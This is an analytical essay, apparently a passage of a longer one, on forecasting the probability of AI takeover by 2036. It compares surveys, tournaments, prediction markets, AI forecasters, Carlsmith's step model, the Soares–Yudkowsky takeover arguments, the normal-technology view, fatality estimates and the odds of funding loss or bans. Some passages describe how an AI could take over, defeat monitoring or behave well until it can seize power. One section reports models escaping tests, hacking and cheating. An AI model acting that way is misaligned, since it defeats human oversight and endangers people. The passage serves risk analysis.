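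The objection is right that the result should be described as the views of people who had already decided the danger was worth devoting their careers to. Someone who expected AGI in 2080 would be less likely to make that choice. This selection doesn't show that their views are wrong, since a person who found good evidence of danger would also be likely to join the field. The researcher survey may have the opposite bias, because people who think AI will kill everyone have a reason not to build it.

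### Four months of argument

The same institute had earlier tested whether long debate would bring people who disagree about such risks closer to agreement. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, some on AI and others on dangers such as nuclear war and pandemics. Participants made forecasts alone, then in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's arguments. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, explains that the rules rewarded both accuracy and arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

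At the end of the tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were about 2% and 12%. The two groups disagreed more about AI than about any other subject in the tournament.

Different dates for capable AI explain little of the eightfold difference over extinction. The superforecasters gave 2060 as the median year for a system that could, among other things, pass for a human in a two-hour conversation with a judge trying to expose it, and the experts gave 2046. But the superforecasters also gave a 75% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2100 that AGI exists, and the AI experts gave 87%, though only five of them answered. If both groups thought AGI would probably arrive this century, the difference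 must come mostly from what they thought would happen afterwards.

The teams' written summaries help explain why so little changed. Some forecasters extrapolated from the recent run of impressive models, while others pointed to 75 years of failed optimistic predictions about AI. Some thought larger models would be enough for AGI, while others expected it to need a fundamental breakthrough. Nothing that happened in four months of 2022 could settle either dispute. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* later found the two groups about equally accurate on 38 short-range questions, so neither side gained a reason to defer to the other.

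Sceptics and worried participants also still disagreed widely at the end of Rosenberg and colleagues' later project. Some readers found this unsurprising because the organisers had picked people for their opposing views. That objection applies less to the tournament, which recruited superforecasters for their records and experts for their knowledge. The tournament does show that at least one group's typical forecast was wrong by a large factor, and that intelligent, motivated people could not work out which group's it was.

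A questionnaire after the tournament gives another reason for doubt. The median superforecaster gave a 3.8% chance that the world economy would grow more than 15% in a single year by 2070, but a 3% chance that it would do so by 2100. The median expert gave 16% and 10%. These answers are contradictory, because anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. The first question called the event "transformative AI" and the second called it economic growth, and this difference in wording was apparently enough to produce the contradiction, even among some of the world's best forecasters.

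### Forecasting websites and markets

Surveys take months, but websites such as Metaculus let users change their forecasts at any time and publish a combined answer. Sarma and colleagues report that in 2020 the median Metaculus forecast for the arrival of AGI was about 2070, and that by early 2026 it was about 2033.

The resolution criteria on such websites are usually easier to meet than AGI itself, and the forecast dates depend heavily on how much easier. In October 2022, the median forecast was 2028 for the easier version of Metaculus' AGI question and 2040 for the harder one. *Forecasting AI Futures*, a Metaculus page that collects such questions, puts the first superintelligence 32 months after the easier kind of AGI.

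The surveys, websites and models that show a general movement towards earlier dates are less independent of one another than Sarma and colleagues think when they call this shared movement stronger evidence. Teams in the 2022 tournament cited Metaculus, the researcher survey and Cotra's biological-anchors report to support their own forecasts, and one argued for deferring to people who had studied the subject longest. When forecasters copy one another, ten similar answers may contain little more information than two or three. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews five kinds of expert forecast and concludes that none is reliable enough either to establish that AGI will come soon or to rule it out.

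Prediction markets give people a financial reason to be right. A share pays $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise, so a price of 15 cents suggests a 15% chance. This works well for elections but badly for events ten years away, because the money stays tied up until then. Suppose "AGI by 2036" trades at 15 cents and a trader is sure the true chance is 5%. She can buy the opposite side for 85 cents and expect to get back 95 cents after ten years, a return of about 1.1% a year. She would probably do better with a savings account, so she doesn't trade, and the price stays at 15 cents. One rich person with shares in AI companies can also move the price when few people trade.

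Extinction is a special case because nobody could collect the winnings. A share that pays $1 if humanity dies out is worthless to its owner whether or not humanity survives. Its price should therefore be close to zero even if the true probability is 50% rather than 0.1%. The same problem affects websites that award points. On Metaculus, 140 people together gave a 2% chance that humans will be extinct five years after AGI. Their answers may well have been sincere, but a user who cared only about her score could safely have answered 0%. Very few users answered other questions on the page, and only two answered one about OpenAI's progress.

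People can get around the payment problem by making the bet a loan. A sceptic pays a believer $100 today, and the believer repays a larger sum in ten years if everyone is still alive. The repayment on an ordinary loan at 5% interest would be $163. A believer who sees a 10% chance of extinction could promise up to $181 and still break even on average, because she expects to repay only nine times in ten. But the larger repayment raises the yearly interest rate only from 5% to 6.1%, and a lender might ask for at least that much extra in case the borrower moved away or ran out of money. We would therefore learn little about a 10% risk even from a well-designed bet.

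### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems can now answer forecasting questions in minutes and for very little money. Metaculus regularly compares a team of the ten best forecasting bots with ten professionals. The bots trailed by about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in the spring of 2026. They trailed by 0.26 points that summer, according to Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. That gap could easily be due to chance. Individual professionals still took the top four places.

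The Forecasting Research Institute had reached a similar conclusion in July from its own test, ForecastBench, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Good Judgment replied in *Not So Fast* that the institute had compared new AI models with superforecasters' forecasts from 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has an interest in the answer, but its point is fair. The objection doesn't apply to the Metaculus result, where people and bots competed in the same season.

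Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, raised a different problem with ForecastBench. On questions taken from prediction markets, forecasters see the current market price. None of the 527 forecasters tested by August, including the superforecasters, had clearly beaten that price, so a system that merely copied it would have looked about as good as the best people. Studies that test AI on past events are weaker still, because the model may have already read the answers, as *AI forecasting in 2026* warns.

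AI forecasters seem to have caught up with professionals on ordinary questions that resolve within months. Takeover is harder to forecast, for two reasons discussed in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026). Many takeover forecasts are conditional, such as the chance of a catastrophe *if* AGI arrives by 2030, and when the institute tested AI on conditional questions about a year earlier, it did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Takeover forecasts also depend on the speed of AI progress, which both people and AI systems have repeatedly underestimated. In the summer of 2026, the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of mathematics' Millennium Prize problems that year, and it did in November. Alexander notes that some experts don't think these misses reveal any special weakness.

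AI models would be most useful here if they could supply an independent forecast. But they learned from text that includes the surveys and arguments above, so their agreement with human forecasters may partly come from repeating what those sources said.

### Combining the answers

Whoever makes the forecasts, someone has to combine them into one number, and the result depends on the method. Suppose three people put the chance of an AI takeover by 2036 at 1%, 10% and 50%. The mean is 20.3%, while the median, the middle answer, is 10%.

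Another method takes the geometric mean of the odds, where odds are the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The three forecasts become odds of 1/99, 1/9 and 1. Their product is 1/891, and the cube root of that, which is the geometric mean, is about 0.104. Dividing 0.104 by 1.104 converts it back to a probability, 9.4%.

So the same three people's forecasts can support a headline of "one in five" or "less than one in ten", depending on the method. Changing one forecast shows what affects each method's result.

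| Three forecasts | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 10%, 50% | 20.3% | 10% | 9.4% |
| 0.01%, 10%, 50% | 20.0% | 10% | 2.2% |
| 1%, 10%, 90% | 33.7% | 10% | 17.8% |

The mean barely changes when the most sceptical person lowers their estimate a hundredfold, but it rises sharply when the most worried person raises theirs. The geometric mean of odds responds to both changes, and a single answer of exactly zero makes the result zero. Seven people in the 2022 tournament gave that answer for extinction from AI. The median stays the same in both cases, which protects it from careless or extreme answers but also loses the information in a well-founded extreme one.

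The better method depends on why the three disagree. If one of them is right and nobody knows which, the chance of takeover is the mean of their probabilities, and a government estimating how many deaths to expect should use it. If each has noticed different evidence and all of them reason well, the geometric mean of odds is more sensible. It also has the advantage that if all three double their odds after reading a report, the group's odds double too, which isn't generally true of the mean.

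The researchers' answers about extinction from AI had a mean of 16.2% and a median of 5%, so a journalist could accurately report either "one in six" or "one in twenty". Their date of 2047 also comes from a mean, because Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. A minority who expect AI very soon can therefore account for much of the 10% chance by 2027, even if most respondents think that date almost impossible.

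Adding forecasters helps only if they know something. Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots did much worse against the professionals than the ten best bots, trailing by 12 points per question. Metaculus could identify the best bots because it had scored them on many questions. Nobody has such a record on AI takeover, so whoever combines the forecasts must decide how much weight to give 59 safety leaders against thousands of researchers. That decision can change the result more than the formula used to combine the forecasts.

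## From a date for capable AI to a probability of takeover

Most of these forecasts only predict when AGI will arrive. AGI could arrive in 2029 and still be under human control in 2060. For AI to take over by the end of 2036, developers would have to build capable enough systems and let them have, or acquire, some power. Some of those systems would then have to pursue goals that their makers did not intend, the safeguards would have to fail, and the takeover attempt would have to succeed. Someone who gives AGI a 60% chance by 2036 still has to estimate how likely the remaining steps are by then.

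### Carlsmith's six steps

The best-known attempt to estimate the probability of takeover is Joseph Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He asked how likely it was that AI systems would permanently disempower humanity by 2070. He considered AI that beats the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as hacking, scientific research or military strategy. It also makes and carries out plans, and understands what it would gain from having power over people. He did not use the term AGI for it. Carlsmith divided the path to disempowerment into steps and estimated the chance of each one assuming all the earlier ones had happened, so the estimates can be multiplied.

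| Step, by 2070 | Chance, given the steps above it | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Such AI becomes possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build AI that would not seek power in unintended ways than AI that would but still looks attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some of the AI in use does seek power, and causes over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
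| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The 65% for capable AI was Carlsmith's own forecast, and he invited readers to substitute theirs. He thought the incentives to build such AI would probably be strong because planning seems useful for much of what people want from AI, though collections of narrow tools might do the same work. He found it much harder to judge how difficult it would be to build safe systems. Developers reward an AI for how it behaves and don't directly control or understand its objectives, so he expected a perfectly safe system to be very hard to make. But an AI only has to behave well in the situations it meets. Testing should also expose many faults before release, and an AI would need rather particular motives to hide them.

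If dangerous systems looked attractive, he expected the less careful developers to use them and the others to feel pressure to follow. A trillion dollars of damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, but far from the end of human control. Governments might respond with recalls, treaties or bans, so he gave only a 40% chance that the damage would escalate until humans permanently lost power.

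Carlsmith called the 5% unstable. It ranged from 1% to 10% depending on his mood, and from about 1% to 40% when he used his lowest and highest estimates for every step. He also regarded it as a lower bound because a catastrophe could happen without all six steps being true, and he would have added a percentage point or two for that. Rohin Shah, who filled in his own numbers for the Alignment Newsletter before looking at Carlsmith's, got 3% and then revised it to about 4%.

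In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10%. Greater confidence that capable AI was coming can't be the whole reason, because even if he had raised the chances of capable AI and of strong incentives to 100%, the other four numbers would have multiplied to only 9.9%. He had already said he was thinking of raising his 40% chance that trillion-dollar damage would grow into a complete loss of power, because the two seemed more closely linked than that.

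### Does multiplying the steps understate the risk?

He said this in reply to Nate Soares (2021), whose *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* put the risk at 77% or higher. Soares objected to the method as well as the numbers, because people who want to look reasonably uncertain tend to give each step about 50%. Three steps at 50% multiply to 12.5% and six to 1.6%, so the answer depends on how many steps the argument is divided into. Soares thought he was susceptible to this too, as he got 77% from a three-step version of the argument (85% × 95% × 95%) and 69% from all six steps.

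The low answers come from mistakenly treating steps as independent when they have a common cause. Suppose AI is equally likely to prove hard or easy to align. If alignment is hard, each of three steps towards takeover has an 80% chance, and if it is easy, each has a 20% chance. Each step then has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying the three gives 12.5%. The correct answer is 26%, the average of 0.8^3 and 0.2^3, because once one step has happened, alignment is probably hard and the remaining steps are more likely.

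Carlsmith knew about this problem and had tried to allow for it. His main reply was that some events really do require several things to happen, such as a person winning the lottery and then being struck by lightning, and that multiplying is the right way to estimate their probability. A forecaster has to choose steps that match the real uncertainties, without hiding steps in a short argument or inventing them in a long one. His own three-step version (65% × 35% × 20%) also came to about 5%, though he admitted that he was already used to thinking in six steps.

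Soares suggested breaking down survival in the same way. If survival requires at least 20 years to prepare, an easy alignment problem and a careful research community, with chances of 50%, 75% and 60%, humanity has only a 22.5% chance of surviving. Carlsmith correctly answered that people might survive without having all three. Soares had made the same kind of point about catastrophe.

The objection is a good reason to check that each probability is conditional on the earlier steps, but it can't explain the difference between 5% and 77%. Soares reaches 77% because he considers nearly every step close to certain.

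### Takeover as the default

Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky believe that AI will take over if anybody builds superintelligence with anything like present methods. To be useful for designing a machine that works in the real world, an AI has to concentrate on whatever makes the machine work, and Soares counts that as planning towards a goal. Developers select systems for their results and can't simply write in the goals. Whatever the goals turn out to be, instrumental convergence would lead the system to gather resources and avoid being switched off. Developers could try to train it to accept being switched off, but Yudkowsky thinks this willingness conflicts with planning well, so he doesn't expect it to last as the system becomes more capable.

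The philosopher David Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, challenges the mathematical results cited in support of instrumental convergence, including one from a 2015 paper by Soares and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen. Even if an AI would benefit from more power, it doesn't follow that it would try to overthrow humanity. If it might fail, and its developers would then retrain or delete it, it could get more of what it wanted by cooperating. Carlsmith has since conceded that his 2021 report paid too little attention to this trade-off. But the trade-off protects people only while the AI is likely to lose, and Soares and Yudkowsky are talking about AI that would probably win.

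Forecasters such as Soares expect AI to win because they think intelligence is the only scarce resource a takeover requires. Soares argued that an AI with an internet connection could earn money anonymously and hire people to do laboratory work. He imagined it making microscopic machines that would spread unnoticed into everyone's bloodstream, then kill everyone at once. Carlsmith thought such scenarios were much harder to construct without advanced nanotechnology, biotechnology or almost unlimited hacking. He also pointed out that the first aeroplanes flew only a few hundred feet, and that it took years of gradual improvement before one could cross the Atlantic.

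They also disagreed about warnings. Soares thought few systems would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone, so there would probably be no warning of that size. If one came, he expected people to fail to learn from it, as he thought they had after the coronavirus pandemic, a $10 trillion disaster that did not lead to a worldwide ban on research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith found this example fairly compelling, but noted that the much smaller nuclear accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island had helped to turn countries away from nuclear power. If a rogue AI killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it, he could imagine research bans and even threats to bomb computing centres. Soares agreed that such a disaster might change minds, but thought a disaster in that narrow range of severity was unlikely.

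A reader of this exchange found the arguments plausible but could not see how anyone could be 95% sure of them when they concern systems that nobody yet knows how to build. That seems fair, because the arguments give good reasons not to assume that a very capable AI will be safe, but much weaker reasons to conclude that it won't be. AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* adds that present models seem far more human than Yudkowsky and other early writers anticipated. This counts somewhat against the argument that an AI would single-mindedly pursue an alien goal, but a humanlike AI might still seize power, since people sometimes do.

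### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject most of this picture. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity. They expect its transformative effects to take decades because companies have to turn models into products, workers have to learn to use them, and organisations and laws have to adapt. In their newsletter of the same name, they write that they don't expect self-improving AI to change this, because many of the limits on what AI can do lie outside the AI and it can't remove them by improving its own design.

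Their separate argument about safety is that people can control AI without first giving it the right goals, which they say "doesn't even seem particularly hard". Control here means limiting what a system can do, whatever its goals, for example by restricting its permissions and monitoring its actions. Either this argument or the one about slow adoption could be right without the other, but the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects both.

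Slow adoption protects better against mass unemployment than against takeover. An attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI, as Kapoor and Narayanan accept in a 2026 essay on misuse for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* An AI acting for itself wouldn't have to wait either, and it might start inside a company that already relied on it to write code and run experiments. But if hospitals, factories and armies were slow to adopt AI, it would have much less to seize. How much this matters depends on whether Soares is right that intelligence is enough to take over.

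Narayanan and Kapoor's case for control also depends on how capable AI can become. Monitoring that catches an AI as clever as its operators may not catch a far cleverer one, but they doubt that AI will far surpass people at most real-world tasks. They predicted, for instance, that it would not meaningfully outperform trained teams at forecasting events such as elections. By the summer of 2026, AI roughly matched professional forecasters, which doesn't refute the prediction but means that further improvement could.

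Narayanan and Kapoor decline to describe the world of 2035 or 2045 because they think human choices could still lead to radically different futures. They do say that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong. Someone undecided between the two camps can therefore end up with an estimate that comes mostly from the view she thinks is probably false. If she gives a 25% chance to a view on which takeover is 90% likely once AGI exists, and a 75% chance to a view on which it is 2% likely, her overall estimate is 24%, and 22.5 percentage points of that come from the first view.

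### What misbehaving models show

In 2021, Carlsmith and Soares were arguing about systems that did not yet exist. By 2026 there was some direct evidence, because models from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped, hacked and cheated. These cases bear mostly on the middle steps, where a system does things its makers did not intend and the safeguards fail to stop it. They show that current training does not reliably prevent such behavior in capable models, and that containment sometimes fails.

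These incidents don't show that the models were seeking power for its own sake or had any plan that outlasted the task. A model that breaks out of its test environment because that is the quickest way to finish its work has done something dangerous, but it may do nothing more with its access once the work is finished. The incidents are also weak evidence about whether safeguards would fail against a takeover attempt, because people discovered what these models had done and could respond, though nobody knows how many other cases went unnoticed. Testers also often remove safeguards or set unusually hard tasks to see what a model will do, so behaviour in tests is a poor guide to how often models act this way in ordinary use.

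Better behaviour in newer models would be equally hard to interpret, because it might mean either that developers had fixed the problem or that the models had become better at recognising tests.

How much the incidents should change a forecast depends on how much more likely they were if alignment is hard than if it is easy. If they were twice as likely, Carlsmith's 40% for the difficulty of building safe systems would rise to 57%, because odds of 2 to 3 become 4 to 3, and his total would rise from 5.1% to 7.3%. Someone who thinks that immature technology always misbehaves, and that developers will fix these faults as they fixed earlier ones, would hardly change their estimate. The incidents are a good reason to raise an estimate of 1%, but they aren't enough on their own to raise it to 50%.

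### Fitting the steps into ten years

Carlsmith's deadline was 2070. A forecast for 2036 also has to account for the time between AGI's arrival and the deadline, which would be eight years for an AGI built in 2028 but only months for one built in 2036. A simple model needs three inputs: the chance that AGI arrives in each year, the chance q that AI ever takes over once AGI exists, and the share F of those takeovers that happen within a given time after AGI arrives.

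P(takeover by the end of 2036) = q × the sum over all years of P(AGI arrives that year) × F(time left)

The table below shows the calculation for a forecaster whose median date for AGI is 2033, the same as that of the AI safety leaders polled in February 2026. Under the assumed timing, half of all takeovers would come within three years of AGI, half of the rest in the next three years, and so on, so F(t) = 1 − 0.5^(t/3). The years are grouped in pairs.

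| AGI arrives in | Chance | Average time left | Takeovers that would come in time | Chance × share in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–28 | 15% | 9 years | 88% | 13.1% |
| 2029–30 | 15% | 7 years | 80% | 12.0% |
| 2031–32 | 15% | 5 years | 69% | 10.3% |
| 2033–34 | 12% | 3 years | 50% | 6.0% |
| 2035–36 | 8% | 1 year | 21% | 1.7% |
| Later or never | 35% | None | None | 0% |
| Total | 100% | | | 43.1% |

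The forecaster gives AGI a 65% chance by the end of 2036, but only 43 of those 65 percentage points count towards takeover, because some takeovers would come after the deadline. If q is 25%, her probability of takeover is about 11%.

The next table repeats the calculation for two other AGI forecasts and several values of q. In the late forecast, AGI has a 15% chance of arriving by the end of 2036, with most of that chance in the second half of the decade. This is close to the view of the LEAP panel's experts. In the early forecast, the chance is 60% by the end of 2028 and 88% by 2036, which is closer to the view of Lifland's group. The lowest q, 8.3%, is the product of Carlsmith's 2021 probabilities for all the steps between capable AI and humanity's loss of power.

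| AGI forecast | q = 8.3% | q = 25% | q = 50% | q = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late | 0.6% | 2% | 4% | 7% |
| Middle | 4% | 11% | 22% | 39% |
| Early | 6% | 18% | 36% | 65% |

A takeover forecast of about 1% comes from late AGI dates and a q of 13%, one of about 10% from the middle dates and a q a little under 25%, and one of 35% from early dates and a q of about 50%. The AGI date explains most of the difference between 1% and 10%, since moving from the late dates to the middle ones raises the forecast almost sixfold. It explains much less of the difference between 10% and 35%. Moving from the middle dates to the early ones raises the forecast by only two-thirds, so the rest has to come from a higher q or a faster takeover. Someone with the middle dates could also reach 35%, but only with a q of about 80%, so two people who both forecast 35% may disagree about both q and when AGI will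 arrive.

Under the late forecast, the probability of takeover by 2036 stays below 8% even if AGI is certain to lead to takeover eventually. Someone who expects AGI around 2050 can therefore agree with Soares about the danger and still give a low probability for 2036.

The delay between AGI and takeover matters too. With the middle dates and a q of 25%, the probability of takeover within ten years is 15% if half of all takeovers would come within one year of AGI, and 5% if half would come within ten years of it. Part of the delay is the time AI takes to get from expert level to superintelligence. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander argues that this gap should be short, because AI went from worse than a child to expert in many fields within a few years, and because chess and Go programs needed only a few more years to go from beating some professionals to beating everyone.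 Shortages of computing power could lengthen the gap, as could the difficulty of learning to surpass people from data that people produced. An AI that expected to grow stronger and avoid discovery would also have reason to behave well for years after it could first have tried to seize power.

The model makes two simplifications that could matter. It assumes that takeover requires AGI, although an AI that was excellent at hacking and strategy but mediocre at everything else might also be able to take over. It also uses the same q for every arrival date, although an early AGI would leave less time to make it safe. Soares told Carlsmith that he would give humanity much better odds if AGI came after 2070. Among the AI safety leaders, those who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risks, but the correlation was weak (−0.25).

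### Takeover and extinction

In 2026, Buck Shlegeris, who leads the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, put the chance of an AI takeover in the next ten years at about 35%. He mostly agreed with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt's estimates of the resulting deaths in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. Greenblatt defines a takeover as AI systems seizing effectively all power against their developers' intentions. If that happens, he thinks about half of the people then alive will die on average, and there is about a 25% chance that humans will be extinct within 300 years as a result.

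If those systems had no reason to keep people alive, Greenblatt expects that everyone would die, probably as a by-product of rapid industrial growth that might boil the oceans. But he estimates that sparing people would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and take less than a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually use, so even a very slight concern for humans might be enough to save them. The AI might have picked up such a concern in training, or, more speculatively, aliens who cared about humans might offer it something in return for sparing them. He thinks there is about a 70% chance that a slight motive exists and is sufficient.

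After allowing for the chance of a stronger motive, he puts extinction through industrial growth at 15%. He adds about 4% for AI that actively wants to kill people or change them beyond recognition, and about 5% for extinction during the takeover itself, which might involve a deliberate pandemic. Together these make up the 25%. In the other 75% of cases, about 35% of people die on average, so the expected share of people who die is roughly half.

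Greenblatt called these low-effort notes on a very speculative subject, and the result depends mostly on the 70%. A reader who accepted the structure of the argument gave no more than a 10% to 15% chance that AI would care about people even slightly. The reader argued that if developers could instil real concern for humans, there would probably have been no takeover. With that one change, extinction becomes the likely result. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?*, an earlier discussion of the same question, was closer to Greenblatt's view, putting billions of deaths after a takeover at "more like a 50% than a 99% chance".

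Multiplying Shlegeris's 35% by Greenblatt's 25% gives about a 9% chance that AI takes over in the next ten years and humans go extinct as a result. The chance that everyone is dead by 2036 would be lower, since Greenblatt imagines most of the deaths within a few years of a takeover but thinks the last ones might take far longer. Hubinger put the chance that all humans die within the decade at over 10%. So Shlegeris, despite his 35% chance of takeover, may think extinction by 2036 is less likely than Hubinger does. To get over 10% from takeover alone, using Greenblatt's 25%, Hubinger would need to put the chance of takeover above 40%.

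## Estimating the chance that AI is shut down

The calculation in the last section did not include the chance that someone would stop AI development before it led to a takeover. Investors could withdraw their money, governments could forbid the work, or the developers could halt it themselves. These routes have such different histories that each needs its own estimate, rather than one overall probability of "shutdown".

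### Loss of funding

AI has lost much of its funding twice. In the early 1970s Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician, to review the field. His 1973 report concluded that AI had nowhere had the impact its founders promised, largely because methods that worked on toy problems failed as the number of possibilities grew. The council then stopped funding AI at all but a few universities. American funding also shrank around the same time, partly because Congress now wanted military research to have a direct military use. Serious British funding returned only in 1983, after a Japanese plan to build intelligent computers had alarmed the government.

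By then AI was fashionable again, and companies were selling expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. At the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a panel discussed whether "dark ages" were coming. Its chairman, Drew McDermott of Yale, described a worst case in which, five years later, the Pentagon's self-driving vehicles had failed, the Japanese project had achieved nothing and the start-ups had collapsed. Roger Schank, who remembered the 1970s, also warned that disappointment would follow the hype. Most of this came true, roughly on time. The market for specialised AI computers collapsed in 1987, the Pentagon's research agency cut its AI budget soon afterwards, and Japan ended its project in 1992 well short of its goals. However, McDermott had presented his scenario as a worst case, not as the most likely outcome.

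AI has had two funding slumps in 70 years. From that record, Laplace's rule gives a crude estimate of a 33% chance of at least one more in the next ten years. But neither slump stopped research. Neural networks that could read handwritten digits, ancestors of today's models, were developed during the second one. The chance that a loss of money halts the whole field must therefore be much lower than 33%.

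People began predicting a third AI winter in about 2018. That January, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus warned that overselling deep learning risked another one. Self-driving cars were late, and in May the researcher Filip Piekniewski also argued that deep learning had been oversold, in a blog post called *AI Winter Is Well on Its Way*. In January 2020 the BBC asked whether a winter was near, and in March 2022 Marcus argued that deep learning was "hitting a wall". ChatGPT came out that November, and investment rose enormously. The sceptics had been right that self-driving cars would take years longer than promised, but investors moved their money to language models instead of leaving the field. Piekniewski had said that nobody could predict the timing of a winter, so his forecast could not miss a date, but it was badly wrong as a guide to the next few years.

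Investors grew fearful again in the autumn of 2026, doubting that spending on AI would pay off. The Next Web reported that the Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy index, fell 5.5% on 5 November to about 12% below its October record. 24/7 Wall St. reported that chip shares lost a quarter of their value over October and November.

Spending has hardly begun to fall. According to The Next Web, Bloomberg counted more than $3 trillion of future commitments by five large companies in late October, including leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI. Fortune's figures for four of them, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, add up to as much as $740 billion of capital spending in 2026. If those four cut that by three-quarters, they would still spend $185 billion a year, more than they spent in 2023, when GPT-4 appeared. Two weeks after the worst day for shares, Anthropic raised $81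 billion in the largest stock-market flotation on record, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

A company that has promised 30 years of rent is more likely to go bankrupt if customers don't come, but its data centres would still exist, and somebody would buy them cheaply. The funders are also different from those of the 1970s and 1980s, when an official at one agency could end a large part of the field. AI companies now have paying customers, and Anthropic had made a profit for two quarters in a row by September, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). A slump that slows the growth of computing power is quite plausible, and one chance in three is a reasonable starting estimate. A loss of funding that stops advanced development for years seems far less likely, perhaps a few per cent.

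### Bans by governments

Governments have often restricted technologies, with very uneven results.

| Technology | Restriction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | International convention, 1972 | Still in force, but the Soviet Union secretly broke it for about two decades |
| Supersonic flight over land in the US | Ban, 1973 | The president ordered its repeal in 2025 |
| Some genetic engineering experiments | Voluntary halt by scientists, 1974 | Safety rules replaced it within about two years |
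| CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Production almost ended |
| Nuclear power in Germany | Phase-out, decided in 2011 | The last reactors closed in 2023 |
| US funding of research that makes some viruses more dangerous | Pause, 2014 | The government lifted it in 2017 |

This list doesn't provide a base rate, because it leaves out the technologies that were never banned despite calls to ban them. It does suggest that bans last when people have a substitute for the banned technology or little use for it. Manufacturers had substitutes for CFCs, Germany could buy other electricity, and armies had little use for germs that might infect their own soldiers. The two halts in biology left researchers with no equally good alternative, and both ended within a few years. AI is more like these two cases, since no substitute for it is in sight.

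Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a halt, acknowledges other differences that would make AI harder to ban. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, notes that private companies run AI whereas governments own nuclear weapons, that the most useful AI is also the most dangerous, and that the world does not yet agree that AI is dangerous at all. He also compares a CFC market of about $10 billion with Nvidia's market value of $4 trillion. This exaggerates the gap, because it compares yearly sales with the value of a whole company, but AI is certainly the bigger industry. Scher argues that AI should be easier to ban in one respect, because a misaligned superintelligence would kill its owners too and so a state gains nothing by building one, though this would only deter governments that believed it.

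Scher and his colleagues drafted a 16-article treaty that would forbid the largest training runs, monitor medium-sized ones, and move AI chips into places that an international agency could inspect. He thinks the agency could track new chips fairly easily, because perhaps three factories make nearly all the crucial parts, and that large data centres are too big to hide. He is much less confident about finding small data centres, checking what chips are used for, and enforcing a ban on AI research. The treaty needs that ban because better algorithms would otherwise keep raising what a given chip can do.

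According to an October analysis in Lawfare, the US Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June 2026 to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. The order shows that a government can take leading models off the market within days under existing law. But it covered only two products for 19 days, so it is a poor precedent for halting development.

Traders misjudged how long even this short episode would last. On 16 June, a prediction market gave a 61% chance that a frontier model would return to American users by 22 June, according to The Monexus' *When the model stops* (2026), but Anthropic's models stayed offline for nine days after that date. In early July, Orrery's *The market moved* reported a market price implying a 31% chance that the American government would remove another Anthropic model before the end of the year. Only about $10,000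 had been traded on that question.

Forecasts of international action are higher than one might expect from the record of bans. In July 2025, users answering Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) gave a 19% chance of such a treaty by 2030, 30% by 2035 and 40% by 2040. These figures imply an annual chance of about 4.6% until 2030 and 3% afterwards, so users thought a treaty was most likely in the next few years. But the treaty need only control *or monitor* AI development, so an agreement to exchange reports on large training runs might count even though it would not stop any of them.

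Manifold's *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development* sets a much harder test. It resolves yes only if, before 1 January 2034, governments adopt a binding halt on training or deploying frontier systems above some threshold, with real enforcement. Either the United States, China, the European Union and Britain must all join, or a smaller group must commit to enforcing the halt against everyone else, with sanctions and credible threats to go further. The market's probability was 23% in March 2026.

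The two forecasts fit together badly. Linear interpolation between Metaculus' figures gives a 28% chance of a monitoring treaty by the start of 2034. A 23% chance of a full moratorium would mean that about four in five such treaties are accompanied by one, which is hard to believe. The moratorium could happen without China, and opinion may have shifted in the eight months between the forecasts, but the more likely explanation is that only nine people had traded on the Manifold question. That question also sets no minimum length for the moratorium, so an agreement that collapsed after a month would count. In February 2025, traders on a separate Manifold question gave only a 5% chance that an international pause on large training runs would be in effect on 1 January 2028.

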